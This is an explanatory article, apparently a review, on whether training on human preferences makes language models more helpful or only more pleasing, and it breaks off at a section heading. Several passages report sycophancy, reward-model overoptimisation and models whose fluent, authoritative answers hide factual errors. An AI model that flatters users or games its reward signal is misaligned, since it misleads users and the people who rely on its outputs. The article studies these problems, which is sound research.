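# Does training on human preferences make language models more helpful, or only more pleasing? Helpfulness, enjoyment and correctness

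## How a base model becomes an assistant, and what "helpful" is taken to mean

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that its developer has trained in two phases. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which produces a *base model*. Everything after that is *post-training*, which turns the base model into a program that answers questions and carries out requests. One part of post-training, *preference tuning*, uses people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

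People who compare the results usually prefer the tuned model, but the reason is disputed. One view is that preference tuning changes how a model talks, and how helpful it seems, far more than what it knows. Comparing that view with its rivals requires knowing something about how the training works and what developers asked people to judge, since "helpful" can mean that an answer reads well, that it is true, or that it benefits the user.

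### From continuing text to answering questions

A base model continues whatever text it receives. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, learned to predict the next word of internet text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) contrasts that skill with performing the task a user wants. In its example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and it responded with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, the assistant OpenAI made from GPT-3, wrote a short explanation that begins with people going to the moon.

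GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation of the prompt. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), an explainer on these methods, points out that training text may contain lists of questions, where one question plausibly follows another. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-3 had learned the facts of the moon landing.

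A suitable opening text can get a base model to answer a question without further training. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, placed 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's question and found that this was enough to make the model behave like an assistant. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the opening that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions. The best text they found became one of the baselines in the experiments.

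*The Assistant Axis* (2026) isolated a direction in the internal activity of two post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to the assistant character. It then pushed the matching base models along that direction while they completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions tended to take the perspective of helpful kinds of people. The paper infers that the assistant character comes mainly from human characters already present in the base model, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI. Two models are a small sample, but the result is consistent with what a long prompt can do.

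### The stages of post-training

The usual first stage is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to imitate example answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such answers and assembled about 13,000 prompts. The model is still trained to predict the next word, but the text now consists of requests followed by good answers, so an answer becomes the most likely continuation of a question. After one pass through the data, the model had begun to overfit, as measured by how well it predicted example answers it had not seen. Further passes still raised its ratings from people, and the researchers trained it for 16 passes.

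Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used no such stage in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's counterpart to the InstructGPT paper. They started from a model they had trained to behave as though the long prompt of fictional conversations always preceded the user's words.

Example answers show a model what to do, and Askell and colleagues observed that comparisons also show it what not to do. For each of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Bai and colleagues had raters hold a conversation with the model, choose between two candidate replies at each turn, and continue from the one they chose.

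People often disagree about such choices. Raters in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers about 63% of the time, on a task where choosing at random would give 50%.

**Fitting a reward model.** A reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its estimate of how highly raters would score the answer. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

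P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made.

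Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written examples averaged zero. The score r reflects whatever influenced the raters, such as accuracy, tone or length, and nobody sets how much each counts. Bai and colleagues tested a reward model that they had trained only on helpfulness data, and the probabilities implied by its scores closely matched how often raters preferred one answer to another. The test did not measure whether the answers were true.

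**Optimising against the reward model.** In the next stage the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Together with the two steps before it, this is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People take no direct part in the last step: the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it carried no human labels. The training objective, in the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, is to find the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

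E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The prompt is x, and y is an answer that the model in training, π, gives to it. E stands for the average over such answers, so the first term is the expected reward. π_base is the fixed starting model, which despite the subscript has often already gone through SFT. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that π gives an answer and the probability that π_base gives it, averaged over π's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π drifts away. A larger β reduces the penalty for drifting, and so means stronger optimisation. The InstructGPT paper instead uses β as a multiplier on the KL term, so its value of 0.02 corresponds to 50 here.

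In the ideal case, the exact solution is to multiply each answer's probability under the starting model by e^(β × reward), then rescale the results so that they add up to one. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and the reward model scores one of them a point higher, that answer rises to 73% of responses with β = 1 and 95% with β = 3. Ideal optimisation only shifts probability among answers that the starting model could already have produced. It is less clear how much this restricts the model in practice, since a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of words.

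Training includes a penalty on drift because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. Bai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained an assistant against one reward model and also scored its answers with the other. The two sets of scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which means that part of the apparent improvement was an artefact of that reward model.

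*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which uses the same comparisons without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which starts from the exact solution above, where the tuned model is the starting model reweighted by reward. Solving that equation for the reward of an answer gives 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio between its tuned and its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share that last term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula then expresses the raters' choices using only the two models' probabilities, and ordinary training can fit it directly. Like RLHF, DPO learns from which answer people liked better.

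Lambert gives an example of how this stage changes a model's writing in *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his textbook on RLHF. He asked two versions of one model, from before and after DPO, "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The SFT version answered in four plain paragraphs. The DPO version gave a longer answer with numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges. Lambert judged the information in the two answers to be similar.

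**Training on checkable tasks.** A later addition to post-training uses no human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The program might compare the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or test whether a reply obeys a stated constraint. This is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, says the main attraction of RLVR is that nobody can flatter a program that runs unit tests, and that such a reward is hard to game as long as passing the check is the same as reaching the goal. The handbook also says that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. For open-ended tasks, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language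 model uses to mark each answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the marking model.

An assistant may thus have gone through imitation, preference tuning and training on checkable tasks, so comparing it with its base model measures their combined effect. If the assistant solves more mathematics problems than the base model, preference tuning may have contributed little to the improvement.

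### What the raters were told

Three papers from 2021 and 2022 shaped how developers ask people about helpfulness, and they differed greatly in how much they left the definition of "helpful" to the rater.

Askell and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". To be helpful, it should clearly attempt the task or answer the question, as concisely as possible, and ask follow-up questions when it needs more information. Ideally it would also redirect ill-informed requests, such as one from somebody who wants to build a website in assembly language and might do better with another approach. In an appendix, they set a higher standard and describe helpfulness as always trying to do what is in people's best interests. That is harder to judge from the response alone, because it depends on what happens afterwards. These were the researchers' definitions, but the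 people comparing answers were typically given a shorter instruction to pick the most helpful and honest response, with no way to verify honesty.

Bai and colleagues deliberately left open what "helpful" meant. They mostly let crowdworkers interpret it as they saw fit, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of careful validation. But when the researchers drew up their list of preferred workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations.

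The same paper gives mixed evidence on whether workers were expected to check facts. The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and observed that they often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Yet in longer instructions, which workers could open from the task screen, the researchers warned that the assistant makes up facts, websites and statistics, and asked workers to check specific claims and not to reward falsehoods. One worked example concerns the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. A reply that quotes $317 is rated "terrible", because the assistant cannot know the price. A reply that admits this and adds that such tickets probably cost a few hundred dollars is rated great, and one that only admits it cannot search the internet is rated good but less helpful. The instructions also require the assistant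 to be polite and friendly, so a pleasant manner was part of the specification from the start.

Ouyang and colleagues gave the fullest guidance. Their instructions for the final evaluation define a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. Examples include writing clearly, answering the question the person meant to ask, not assuming that "football" means American football, and avoiding long or rambling answers. A separate entry on truthfulness calls for accurate information and for correcting false premises in the question. Raters had to judge accuracy, but the published excerpt does not explain how. For most tasks, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, unless one output was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law.

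That ranking applied to the evaluation. When the same project's raters produced the training data, they followed the opposite order, putting helpfulness to the user first. The reward model learned from those judgements, so the final evaluation used a stricter standard than the training had.

The two projects also differ in how closely their raters resembled real users. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own requests, so they knew what they meant, but they were paid to think of something to ask and presumably had little need for the answer. OpenAI's raters mostly judged answers to other people's prompts and had to guess what those people wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong.

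### Perceived helpfulness, correctness and benefit

None of these instructions fully separates three properties of an answer. *Perceived helpfulness* is how helpful a rater or user finds the answer when reading it. *Correctness* is whether the answer is true, or passes the task's own check, whatever anyone thinks of it. *Benefit* is what the user gains afterwards, such as a finished task, a better decision or something learned.

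Take a tenant whose radiator is hot at the bottom and cold at the top, and who asks an assistant what to do before guests arrive. The cause is trapped air, and the remedy is to open a small valve with a radiator key. Consider three possible replies:

- The assistant explains, accurately and in an engineer's vocabulary, that a pocket of gas is impeding circulation and that the tenant should open the bleed valve. The tenant does not know what a bleed valve is and gives up. The answer is correct, but it neither seems helpful nor does any good.
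- The assistant sympathises and sets out five clear steps for turning up the boiler. The tenant is grateful and follows them, and the top of the radiator stays cold. This reply has perceived helpfulness alone.
- The assistant replies curtly that the pump has failed and that this is the landlord's business. The diagnosis is wrong and the tenant finds the answer useless, but rings the landlord anyway, who comes round with a key and lets the air out. The tenant has benefited from an answer that was neither correct nor welcome.

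Most real answers have more than one of these properties, and good ones have all three, but each has to be measured differently. A rater's choice records perceived helpfulness, and it reflects correctness only as far as the rater knows the subject or looks things up. Raters mostly can't see whether an answer benefits the person who uses it. Ouyang and colleagues had the same problem with harm. They stopped asking raters whether an output was potentially harmful because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

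A reward model can also confuse the first two properties. One test item of Bai and colleagues asks how American presidential elections work. In the honest reply, the assistant says it does not know and suggests a search. The other reply is fluent and claims an official source, but it gives the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward model scored the fluent reply much higher. Researchers had written both replies by hand, and the model had learned only from machine-written text, so the example shows that such an error can happen but gives little indication of how often.

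*Sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, is one way an answer can seem better than it is. Shapira and colleagues give as examples endorsing a false assertion, confirming a mistaken calculation and accepting a flawed premise. The user can imply the belief without stating it, for example by asking why experts lie about climate change. Shapira and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from incompetence, so a model that gets a sum wrong when the user has offered no opinion has made an ordinary mistake.

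*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The confidence may be stated in words or computed from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Askell and colleagues give the example that an assistant should be correct 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. A model that is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence is better calibrated, though less accurate, than one that is right on 90% and always reports certainty. A user who relies on the second model's certainty when deciding whether to double-check an answer would be misled one time in ten.

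### Four views of what the training achieves

In 2022 OpenAI said its training procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. The *superficial alignment hypothesis* is the more general claim that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while later training teaches format and style. Its most direct opponents argue that later training, especially on tasks with checkable answers, also changes what a model can do. Others accept that much of the change is in manner and count it as real help, because people get more out of an assistant that is pleasant and easy to use. Critics of training on human approval fear that it teaches models to give answers that look right to the people judging them, whether or not the answers are right.

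## The view that preference tuning changes manner and leaves knowledge alone

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* and gave it its usual wording. They proposed that nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining, and that alignment (here, post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A "subdistribution of formats" is one of the many kinds of writing in pretraining text. A base model can continue a sarcastic forum thread, an exam paper or an encyclopedia entry. On this view, post-training makes it settle on text in which somebody asks a question and gets a helpful answer.

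The main argument for the hypothesis is that a thousand example answers cannot contain everything an assistant can talk about, so if they are enough to turn a base model into a good assistant, the knowledge in its answers must have come from pretraining. Supporters also cite how few of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) need to change, and how well a base model behaves with a suitable prompt. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, distinguish these three arguments. They also object that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and restate it in terms of the length of the shortest program that gets a model to perform a task.

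### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis on LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta. They took 750 examples from online communities: 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles and 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The 1,000 examples contained about 750,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a few novels.

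The researchers who built LIMA wanted varied questions but answers in one consistent style. They therefore discarded Stack Exchange answers that were very short or in the first person, and many of the answers they wrote themselves begin by acknowledging the question. They trained LIMA on these examples using only SFT, with no reward model or reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested LIMA on 300 new prompts, 230 that they wrote and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA.

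The DaVinci003 result seems to count most against preference tuning, but the two assistants came from different base models, and LIMA may simply have had the better one. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is cleaner because both assistants started from the same base model. Alpaca trained on 52,000 examples, yet the crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. In further experiments on a smaller LLaMA model, increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold did not improve ChatGPT's helpfulness grades for the answers, whereas filtering the examples for quality and style raised them by half a point on a six-point scale.

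Zhou and colleagues also added 30 example conversations to the original thousand training examples. The share of replies they rated excellent in live conversations rose from 45% to 76%. They argue that such a large improvement from 30 examples means the model already had the ability to converse. This is plausible, but they held only ten conversations with each version.

These comparisons give limited evidence about knowledge. Crowd workers were told to imagine that they had written the prompt and to pick the better answer, which measures perceived helpfulness. Nobody scored the answers against a list of correct facts, and many of the prompts, such as requests for advice or a comedy sketch, have no correct answer. A high score does show that LIMA had enough knowledge to avoid mistakes that a crowd worker would notice and mind. It doesn't show that LIMA had as much knowledge as GPT-4, or that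 it had kept all of its base model's knowledge, since the base model was not in the comparison.

One of the published conversations shows how easily a factual error can go unchallenged. LIMA's first reply mentions Neil Armstrong's famous first step on the Moon. A few turns later, in a story about the landing, the model has Buzz Aldrin step out first and Armstrong follow. The person testing it replied "cool" and asked for a one-sentence summary.

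### Comparing the two models token by token

LIMA's evidence is indirect, because it infers what post-training does from how little of it a model needs. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the change itself. Their method has four steps:

1. Give a question to the tuned model and record its answer, always taking the most probable next token.
2. At each position in that answer, give the base model the question and the part of the answer that comes before.
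3. Rank all the tokens the base model could write next by their probability, and find the tuned model's choice in that ranking.
4. Call the position "unshifted" if the tuned model's choice ranks first, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower.

Across 1,000 prompts, Llama-2-7b and its chat version had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions. Another 14.5% of positions were marginal, and just under 8% were shifted. Shifted positions were about as rare in two other pairs of models, whose tuned versions were trained with SFT only.

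The tokens that shifted mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot". In an example where the answer is the Chihuahua, the breed's name and most of the details about its weight and length did not shift. The shifts were also concentrated at the start of an answer. Given the tuned model's opening words, the base model mostly continued as the tuned model would have. Lin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge in the answers comes from the base model.

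This is good evidence that the base model could supply the facts in these answers. It is weaker evidence that tuning has only a small effect, because the procedure returns the base model to the tuned model's text after each choice. The base model's first choice differed from the tuned model's at more than one position in five, so if it had written freely, it would usually have departed from the tuned answer within a few words.

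Counting tokens also treats them all as equally important, although an early "sorry" can turn an answer into a refusal, and "cannot" in place of "can" reverses a claim. Most other tokens follow from grammar and the preceding text, so two competent models would agree on them whatever else they disagreed about. Finally, the count doesn't measure correctness, because if both models make the same false claim, its tokens count as unshifted.

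### How far a prompt can go

If a base model needs only the right opening, a prompt should be able to provide it. Anthropic had already used a 4,600-word prompt this way in 2021. Lin and colleagues used a 671-word prompt and called the method URIAL. The prompt contains a description of how a good assistant behaves and three example questions with answers. The team wrote the answers in ChatGPT's style, first engaging with the question, then listing details where a list was suitable, and ending with a short summary.

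GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored them on safety. With this prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its official tuned version. Llama-2-70b averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for the version trained with RLHF. The smaller Llama-2-7b averaged 4.33, below its tuned version's 4.47. Lin and colleagues did not recommend replacing tuning everywhere, and they mentioned coding, mathematics and interactive agents as areas that may still need it.

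Changing the prompt raised Llama-2-7b's factuality score without changing the model's parameters. The model scored 3.14 with a bare template, 3.56 with plainly written examples and 4.16 with URIAL, while the RLHF version scored 4.26. The model cannot have learned facts about the test questions from three examples on other subjects. Either the prompt got the model to express more of what it already knew, or GPT-4 gave higher scores to the answers because they were more polished. The first explanation supports the hypothesis, but the second would mean that the factuality score partly measures style. The experiment doesn't show which is right.

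Later work found a larger gap between prompting and tuning. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on the MT-Bench test, in which GPT-4 grades answers to an opening question and a follow-up on a ten-point scale. The base version of GPT-4, prompted with URIAL, scored 7.96 on the opening questions and 5.04 on the follow-ups. The tuned version scored 8.96 and 9.03. Across nine pairs of models, prompting beat tuning on the opening questions in only two, both from the original URIAL experiments, and it scored lower on the follow-ups in every pair.

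URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, which explains part of the second result. When the researchers extended the examples to two turns, the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's 7.73. Adding more single-turn examples improved answers to the opening questions, but the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

Zhao and colleagues found that some of URIAL's success had little to do with its examples. With the same settings for choosing tokens, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 with no prompt and 7.00 with URIAL. They also tested URIAL with each answer moved to the wrong question. This left the style of the prompt unchanged, but Mistral's score fell to 5.04, lower than with no prompt. So the content of the examples matters too, at least in that each answer has to fit its question.

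When a prompt gets a good answer from a base model, the model must already have been able to produce it. A failed prompt is weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability or may only need a better prompt. The shortfall on MT-Bench therefore shows that known prompts do not replace full tuning, but it doesn't settle whether tuning added knowledge, particularly as the grades came from a model judging overall quality.

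### Where raters and factual tests disagreed

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest case of a change in manner that people mistook for a broader improvement. At the time, several groups claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT by training small open models on its answers. The researchers trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters in the same way, using conversations that people had posted online, and evaluated them in two ways.

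In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The second evaluation used standard tests, including Natural Questions, a test of short facts of the sort found in Wikipedia. On that test the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20, its imitation version 15 and ChatGPT 31. Imitation training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17 to 10. The imitation models also did no better than their base models on the tests of general knowledge and programming.

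Imitation training had changed the model's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83%. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and 98% of the imitation model's. In one example, the imitation model explains a reinforcement learning technique with the same overview, list and closing summary as ChatGPT, but the researchers marked its explanation as completely inaccurate. They observe that crowd workers who lack expertise or time can miss such errors.

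Another result in the same paper fits the hypothesis less well. When Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned on a fairly small set of about 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT instead of general conversations, the larger model's score on Natural Questions, a factual test, rose from 20 to 27.

The test gives credit only when an answer exactly matches the expected one, which makes it hard to say how much knowledge either model gained or lost. A model that has learned to chat may lose points for facts it knows, and a model that has practised giving brief answers may gain points without learning anything. The researchers attribute the declines to a conflict between conversational training and the form of the tests. However, the gap between the raters' verdict and the test results is too large for this to explain, since even the base model, before any further training, was well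 behind ChatGPT.

### Style changes quickly, facts slowly

Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured style and facts separately. They first had ChatGPT rewrite a sample of documents, changing only the topic, the style or the facts in each version. An abstract might become a casual explanation of the same findings, or an equally formal abstract with false findings. They then trained three base models on up to a million biomedical abstracts, using ordinary next-word prediction.

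The measurement uses the probability that a model assigns to a whole document, which they treat as approximately a product:

p(document) = p(topic) × p(facts | topic) × p(style | topic)

Two versions that differ only in style share the first two factors, so dividing one version's probability by the other's cancels those factors and leaves the ratio of the two styles' probabilities. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over about 1,000 pairs shows how strongly the model favours academic over casual writing. The same calculation on true and false versions shows how strongly it favours the true ones, and repeating both calculations during training shows how fast each preference grows.

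The model's preference for biomedical topics and academic style grew quickly, especially over the first ten or so tokens of a document, where 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts were enough to establish it. Lin and colleagues also found the largest differences at the start of an answer. The preference for true facts grew steadily but more slowly, and made up a small part of the total change. When Zhang and Wu trained only a small share of the parameters, well under 0.1%, the model picked up topic and style almost as well as before but learned noticeably fewer facts from the larger training sets.

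Training on formal abstracts is very different from training on people's preferences, so this finding supports the hypothesis only by analogy. It does suggest why a thousand examples might change a model's manner and little else. It also suggests that the result depends on the amount of training, because the models did learn facts, and learned more as the number of abstracts grew. Zhang and Wu also acknowledge that style and content cannot always be separated, as with technical terms, which belong to both.

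Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, call the hypothesis a dominant perspective. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and in the models they studied, SFT altered the internal activity of the last layers most and left the middle fairly stable. That pattern sounds literally superficial, but the layers that normally change most were not the best ones to train. When the researchers trained only the middle layers, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% under a standard method that spreads the changes over all layers.

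### One question before and after preference tuning

Most of this evidence concerns SFT or an imitation of it. LIMA had no preference tuning, and the comparison of Llama-2 with its chat version covers SFT and preference tuning together. Lambert's textbook prints two answers to a question about RLHF that isolate the effect of preference tuning, but they are only one pair. They come from Tülu 3 70B, an open model from 2024, whose DPO training included a correction to discourage unnecessary length.

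| | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 280 words | About 530 words |
| Layout | Four paragraphs | Introduction, five numbered points with bold labels, headed lists of applications and challenges, closing paragraph |
| In both answers | People supply the feedback in place of a hand-written reward; it can take several forms; it is costly and inconsistent; uses include robotics, games and language | The same |
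| In one answer only | An agent may find unintended ways to maximise a reward; use in controlling prosthetics | An agent can infer a reward function from pairwise comparisons; inverse reinforcement learning; use in recommendation systems; risk of manipulated feedback; generating artificial feedback |

Lambert is right that the answers contain similar information. They also share a weakness, since both describe people giving feedback in real time, which is not how developers usually train chat assistants. But only the second answer explains inferring a reward function from pairwise comparisons, which is the central idea of RLHF for language models. The first just lists "preferences between actions" as one possible kind of feedback. That explanation, rather than the bold labels, is why somebody who wanted to understand the method would learn more from the second answer.

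The example shows that a preference for fuller answers can change which facts a reader receives, even if the model's knowledge stays the same. It does not show that the model learned the fact from DPO. The SFT version might well have explained pairwise comparisons in reply to a follow-up question or in a second attempt at the same question, and a longer answer has room for more facts.

### From "little data suffices" to "nothing but style changed"

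The argument from quantity supports the first half of the hypothesis well. LIMA could answer questions on far more subjects than its thousand examples covered, so most of its knowledge must have come from pretraining. The second half, that later training teaches only format and style, needs a further inference, and much less evidence supports that inference.

One difficulty is that LIMA's success with a thousand examples shows only what a small amount of tuning can achieve. Developers now train on far more data, including tasks with checkable answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite critics, including Raghavendra and colleagues, who found that many tasks need substantial post-training before performance stops improving. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than earlier studies suggested.

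The inference is weakest where it treats everything that isn't new knowledge as style. A model can contain information that its answers don't reflect, and training can change whether they do. Laubrock (2026) examined this in *Represented but misread* by training simple classifiers on the internal activity of six base models and their post-trained versions. When the models read statements containing a negation, the classifiers could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model. But several of the base models answered poorly when asked whether such statements were true, and post-training fixed this. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average, although the classifiers could still separate the two kinds of text well.

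Laubrock considers these results largely consistent with the hypothesis as it applies to the model's representation of the text. But he also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about the authorship of news texts to a set of fine-tuning data. The extra examples made the model's answers more accurate on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, where it tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa. The classifiers' results for the texts themselves hardly changed. The added examples, only twice as many as in LIMA's dataset, changed which answers were correct, though there was little sign of new knowledge and the change was not one of style.

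## The view that post-training also changes what a model can do

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis point to tasks with right and wrong answers, where models improve after post-training by more than a new tone or layout would seem to explain. Most of their evidence comes from SFT or from training on checkable tasks. Relatively little comes from preference tuning, which may not have the same effects.

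### More examples, fewer mistakes

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the claim that a few examples are enough. Using only SFT, they trained base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples, from 100 to several thousand. The tasks were school mathematics, programming, following detailed instructions, and answering questions that require chaining two facts together.

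Accuracy rose with the number of examples roughly according to a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

P is the percentage of correct answers, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. A larger b means that extra examples help less. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula gives about 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with the full training set of 7,500. It can hold only over a limited range, since it gives zero accuracy with no examples and more than 100% with enough of them.

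The programming results support the critics less. For Llama-3-8B, b is 23.43, so ten times as many examples would raise the score by only about 10%. The same increase would raise the older Llama-2-7B's score by 38%. One explanation is that Llama-3 had already learned to program during pretraining and needed to learn little more than the right format, as the hypothesis predicts.

To find out what the extra examples improved, the researchers collected the Llama-3 models' wrong answers and had OpenAI's GPT-4o check them for different kinds of error. The training examples followed a set format, with a series of smaller questions and answers leading to the final one. Formatting errors levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. On the fitted curve for mathematics, accuracy rises by another 26 percentage points after the model has learned the format. The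 researchers found a similar trend on GSM1k, a separate set of problems they used in case the base model had seen GSM8K during pretraining.

They also compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the mathematics version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA paper's prompt, it preferred the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24% of the time. On the two-fact questions, it favoured the more accurate model by 57% to 20%. A human rater might have noticed more of the wrong sums, but the mathematics result suggests that comparisons like LIMA's can miss a threefold difference in accuracy.

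### New facts, and questions that build on them

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the hypothesis's claim about knowledge, using 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training data ended. For each event, they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023 (Miley Cyrus), and one that needs an extra step, such as who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

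The researchers compared the base model with a version they had fine-tuned on 2,700 question-and-answer examples, which taught it to recall the relevant event and then work through the steps. These examples contained none of the new events. The researchers then supplied the new facts either by fine-tuning the model on them or by putting the relevant event in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

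| | Direct question: base | Direct question: trained on steps | Two-step question: base | Two-step question: trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new facts | 8 | 32 | 12 | 27 |
| After fine-tuning on the facts | 65 | 81 | 37 | 55 |
| With the fact in the prompt | 49 | 86 | 34 | 71 |

The rise from 8 to 65 shows that SFT can add knowledge, since no prompt could have drawn most of these facts out of the base model. Memorisation accounts for much of the rise, because the direct questions in the test were also used in the fine-tuning. But the score on two-step questions, which were not used in the fine-tuning, also rose, from 12 to 37.

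The researchers conclude that training on reasoning makes a model better at both learning new facts and using them, but their figures support the claim about using facts better than the claim about learning them. Fine-tuning on the facts raised the base model's score by 57 points on direct questions and 25 on two-step questions. For the model trained on steps, the gains were 49 and 28 points. That model finished higher mainly because it had started higher. It answered 32% of direct questions correctly before the fine-tuning, so it may have guessed some answers or used knowledge that the base model had but didn't use.

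Training on steps made a much larger difference when the prompt included the fact. Adding the fact raised the base model's score on two-step questions by 22 points, to 34, and the score of the model trained on steps by 44, to 71. Some of that 37-point advantage came from learning to answer questions, because a base model fine-tuned on LIMA's general examples scored 48 with the fact in the prompt. Those examples account for about 14 points, and the remaining 23 seem to require practice with this kind of question.

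### Changing only the choice of tokens

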